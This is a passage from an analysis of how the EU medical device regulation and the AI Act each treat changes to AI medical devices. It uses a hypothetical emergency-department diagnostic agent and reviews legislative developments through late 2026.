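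Once a notified body has certified a device's own technical file, Annex IX of the device regulation requires the manufacturer to get the body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The manufacturer describes the change in advance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For devices that the notified body checks by sampling, the manufacturer must report plans for substantial changes to its quality management system or its range of devices.

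### A flowchart for older certificates

Most of this depends on what "could affect" safety or performance. MDCG's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), also known as MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1, has a flowchart for a similar question, but it covers only devices with certificates issued under the older directives that the device regulation replaced. These devices can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, as long as the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or intended purpose. The guidance doesn't govern a clinical agent launched today, which can't have such a certificate, but it still shows how European device regulators think about software.

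The main chart begins with changes that belong to a corrective action. If a national authority has accepted the action, the change is not significant. Otherwise the manufacturer checks whether it is changing the intended purpose, the design, the software, a material or the sterilisation. Each "yes" leads to a more detailed chart. The one for software has five questions:

1. Is there a new or major change of operating system or of any component?
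2. Is there a new or modified architecture or database structure, or a changed algorithm?
3. Does an algorithm that runs in a closed loop replace input that a user had to give?
4. Is there a new user interface, medical feature, connection to other devices or way of presenting data?
5. Does the change worsen the balance of benefit and risk?

If any answer is "yes", the change is significant, and the manufacturer needs a certificate under the current regulation before it can sell the changed device. MDCG gives examples of both significant and non-significant changes.

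| Not significant, if the balance of benefit and risk doesn't worsen | Significant |
|---|---|
| A bug fix that restores the original specification | An algorithm change that may alter the diagnosis or therapy |
| A security update | A closed-loop algorithm in place of required user input |
| Switching off a feature that doesn't interact with others | A new wireless link to a glucose monitor |

Read literally, the chart's second question covers every changed algorithm, whereas the examples in the surrounding text cover only changes that may alter diagnosis or therapy. This difference matters much less for a language model than for a conventional program. An engineer can often show that a change to a conventional program does not affect the medical result, but almost any new version of a language model could suggest a different diagnosis to somebody.

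Two hardware examples are more relevant to agents than the software ones. A new stent length is a significant change if it falls outside the range of lengths that the notified body has already certified, but not if it falls within that range. The range is an operating envelope assessed at its limits. A manufacturer may also extend a product's shelf life if it validates the extension under a protocol that the notified body has approved, which is a small change plan. Both approaches work because engineers know a lot about how metal and packaging behave between two tested points, whereas nobody knows as much about how an agent's memory behaves.

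Device makers may use this flowchart again from August 2028 to judge whether a significant change has ended the AI Act's grace period. They would need care, because the AI Act's test excludes changes that the provider foresaw, while the flowchart has no general exception for foreseen changes.

### Planned changes under both laws

The 2025 joint guidance calls substantial modification an "autonomous concept" of the AI Act. A change can therefore be significant under device law without being a substantial modification, or vice versa. The law firm Bird & Bird warns that the two frameworks may be hard to align. The MDCG has deferred the question until the Commission publishes its general guidelines on substantial modification, which will then need to be interpreted for devices.

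If the vendor of a diagnostic system replaces its full event log with a short summary to save storage, a device assessor might see no effect on safety or performance. But the change affects compliance with the logging requirements in Article 12 of the AI Act, so the system would probably need a new assessment unless the vendor had foreseen the change. Retraining the system exactly as the vendor had planned is not a substantial modification under the AI Act, but it may alter diagnoses, and a notified body would expect to approve that kind of change under the medical device rules.

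In the second case, MDCG concludes that pre-determined changes the notified body assessed at the start should not count as changes to the certified device under Annex IX, just as they are not substantial modifications. The file must set out the performance expected at the start and how the manufacturer will validate and manage later changes.

This would give European manufacturers something close to an American change plan without new legislation. The legal basis is weak, though, because MDCG's non-binding document takes an exception from one regulation and applies it to another that doesn't contain it. The document also ties the exception to systems that continue to learn after sale. In CERRE's hospital example, the vendor recalibrates the surgical risk score by hand, so a cautious notified body could still insist on approving each update.

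### A clinical agent in an emergency department

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an agent that reads patients' notes, orders tests and suggests diagnoses to the doctor on duty. A missed diagnosis could kill a patient, so the agent is class III and the notified body has examined the technical file for this specific agent. In pre-market tests, the agent usually responded to breathlessness by ordering a D-dimer, a blood test that helps rule out clots, and then read the older notes while it waited for the result.

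One night the laboratory system is slow to respond while the agent is assessing a 34-year-old woman with a clot in her lung. The agent reads her older notes first, so it finds that she had panic attacks in 2019, suggests anxiety and orders no blood test. The doctor agrees, with eleven other people waiting.

The new order of steps does not count as a change under either law, because the notified body certified a device that chooses which notes to read and which tests to order. Under device law, the result is a possible performance failure, which the vendor must investigate, correct, and report if it meets the definition of a serious incident. Article 20 of the AI Act would have a similar effect.

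The vendor then rewrites the agent's instructions so that it always orders the D-dimer test for breathless patients before it opens old notes. This change may alter diagnoses, so it needs the notified body's approval, even though the harmful sequence it corrects needed none.

This has some justification, because the harmful sequence affected one patient, while the repair affects every breathless patient from then on. If the agent used to order the test for 40 of 100 such patients a week and now orders it for all 100, and 30% of the additional results are false alarms, the hospital may carry out 18 more CT scans a week. Someone independent should review that effect. The exception for corrective actions in the older guidance shows one way to avoid delay, though MDCG notes that the manufacturer must still submit the change to its notified body even if an authority has accepted it.

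The table applies both tests to other things the agent might do. The answers are inferred from the wording of the rules, with the flowchart as a guide.

| What the agent does | A change under device law? | A substantial modification under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| It orders a scan before a blood test, or the reverse | No | No |
| It words its summary for the doctor differently | No | No |
| It suggests a diagnosis for a child, although the vendor certified it for adults | No, this is use outside the intended purpose | Not from one case, but possibly if the hospital makes it a practice |
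| It starts to read data from a patient's own glucose monitor | Yes, if the certified design didn't include the connection | Probably, if the vendor didn't foresee it |
| It orders tests without the doctor's approval that the design required | Yes, if someone removed the approval step; otherwise it is a malfunction | Probably, if someone removed the step |
| It saves a note that alters its suggestions for later patients | Probably, unless the vendor planned it | Not if the vendor planned and assessed it |

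The second row shows why people need to apply the flowchart with judgment. Under the flowchart, a new way of presenting medical data is a significant change, but an agent that writes its own summaries presents data in a new way several times an hour. The rule makes sense only for formats that the manufacturer introduces, because a doctor who has learned to read one screen may misread another. An agent whose summaries vary a great deal could mislead doctors in the same way, but usability tests before sale should cover that risk.

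Most of the agent's choices at runtime therefore count as the device's performance rather than changes to it, and device law covers them only through the evidence for the original certificate and the monitoring afterwards. The choices that count as changes either persist beyond the current patient's case or extend the device beyond its certified design. The vendor can block many of these in advance. MDCG reads the AI Act's oversight rule as calling for built-in constraints that the system can't override, such as an ordering tool that rejects any connection missing from the certified list.

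A hospital that builds the same agent for its own use may qualify for the device regulation's exemption for in-house devices. No notified body is involved in that case, and MDCG concludes that such a device is not high-risk under the rule for regulated products. The hospital must meet several conditions, and the agent would still fall within Annex III if it triaged emergency patients. But a hospital can now assemble an agent from a general-purpose model and a few tools much more easily than it could once build diagnostic software, so the exemption may cover far more ambitious products than its drafters expected. MDCG and the Artificial Intelligence Board have promised further guidance on the exemption.

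### Why devices stayed under both laws

The European Parliament at first wanted device law to be the main route for regulating AI medical devices. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products listed in Section A of its Annex I, including medical devices, while products in Section B are mostly left to their own sector's law. On 26 March 2026, Parliament voted to abolish Section A and move its contents to Section B, according to IPN's summary for device makers, *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. Negotiations with the member states failed on 28 April but succeeded in early May. Parliament's position of 16 June, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), replaced the March amendments and left medical devices in Section A.

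Industry got a smaller concession in the final regulation, which added Article 2(13) to the Act. This article allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in regulated products, provided that the product's own law gives equivalent or higher protection on the point concerned and the limitation does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying the systems and requirements covered by 2 August 2027. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to fold the Act's requirements into existing procedures.

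Risk management looks like a good candidate for a limitation, since device law already requires it throughout a product's life. Logging looks like a poor candidate because device law makes a product traceable through the supply chain, while the AI Act's logs record what the product did. Investigators would need those logs to find out why the agent never ordered the D-dimer.

The Commission can't use this power to merge the two tests for changes. The duty to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification is in Article 43, which this power doesn't cover. Limiting a requirement could indirectly narrow that duty, because a change can't affect compliance with a requirement that no longer applies, but the separate test would remain.

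Machinery is now in Section B, as device makers wanted for their own products. The Commission must therefore add AI requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect the Act's essential requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. Article 43 is not on that list, so machinery law alone will determine when a changed machine needs a new assessment. The maker of an AI-controlled robot arm will have to apply one test, while the maker of the clinical agent will have to apply two. The recital cites the "specific nature of machinery" and the need to simplify, which gives device makers little explanation for the difference.

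### The case against double regulation, and the next attempt

MedTech Europe (2026), the trade association for device makers, consistently argued for putting the AI requirements into device law. It says this would avoid overlapping obligations while keeping high standards of safety and performance. The argument is fairly weak on paperwork, because the Act already allows one technical file, one quality management system and one assessment. It is stronger on changes, because a vendor that updates its agent every month has to decide 24 times a year whether an update needs approval, once under each regulation for every update, and the two tests can produce different results.

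The shortage of assessors also supports the industry's case. There were very few notified bodies when the device regulation took effect, and the Commission's latest proposal, circulated by the Council of the EU, describes the bottlenecks that followed. Under the July amendments, notified bodies for devices can temporarily check the AI requirements if an authority has already examined their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If many of them decide that assessing AI isn't worth the effort, the bottlenecks could return.

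The argument for keeping both laws is that they cover different risks. The legislature's list of AI-specific risks includes bias, unpredictable behaviour, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency, and the MDCG agrees that the device regulation doesn't explicitly address such risks. The AI Act also adds a duty to monitor how a device interacts with other AI systems, which was missing in the hospital with four linked products.

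These arguments support keeping the requirements, but they don't show that the requirements need a separate law. Copying them into device law, as the EU plans to do for machinery, would protect patients equally well and leave a single test for changes. The risk is delay. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, points out that under Section B, the high-risk requirements apply to devices only once the Commission adopts an act applying them. If the Commission is as late with those acts as the standards bodies have been with the standards, agents like this one could spend years under rules that barely mention AI. It would be better to write the new requirements first and move devices to Section B afterwards.

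The question is open again because the Commission's separate December 2025 proposal to revise the device regulations would also move them to Section B. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects that revision to become the main forum for the dispute. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The health ministers have agreed on their own position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December.

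The proposal would also give change plans a proper legal basis. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, explains that notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes that need no prior notice, changes that need no prior approval and changes that must wait for approval. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would agree on a change control plan. Bristows points out that the manufacturer could then make the pre-approved changes without going back to the notified body. A Commission official told RAPS that the aim was to make it easier to change software, including AI. Baker McKenzie expects a delay even after adoption, because notified bodies will first have to update their procedures and contracts. In Europe, a body that the manufacturer chooses and pays would decide on these plans, whereas in the US the FDA does. This makes it more important for authorities to check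 how strict the plans are.

In a position paper on the revision, MedTech Europe (2026) supports the streamlined rules on changes and wants to replace five-year certificates with ones that have no fixed expiry date and are reviewed periodically according to risk. The TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that the ministers' version would leave safety gaps by reducing independent checks. The association represents companies that sell such checks, but the concern is fair for a device whose behaviour can change while its design stays the same. A five-year certificate doesn't give much protection against such changes either. An annual review would be better for the clinical agent, provided that the notified body examines a sample of real cases, including some in which the agent decided that no test was necessary.
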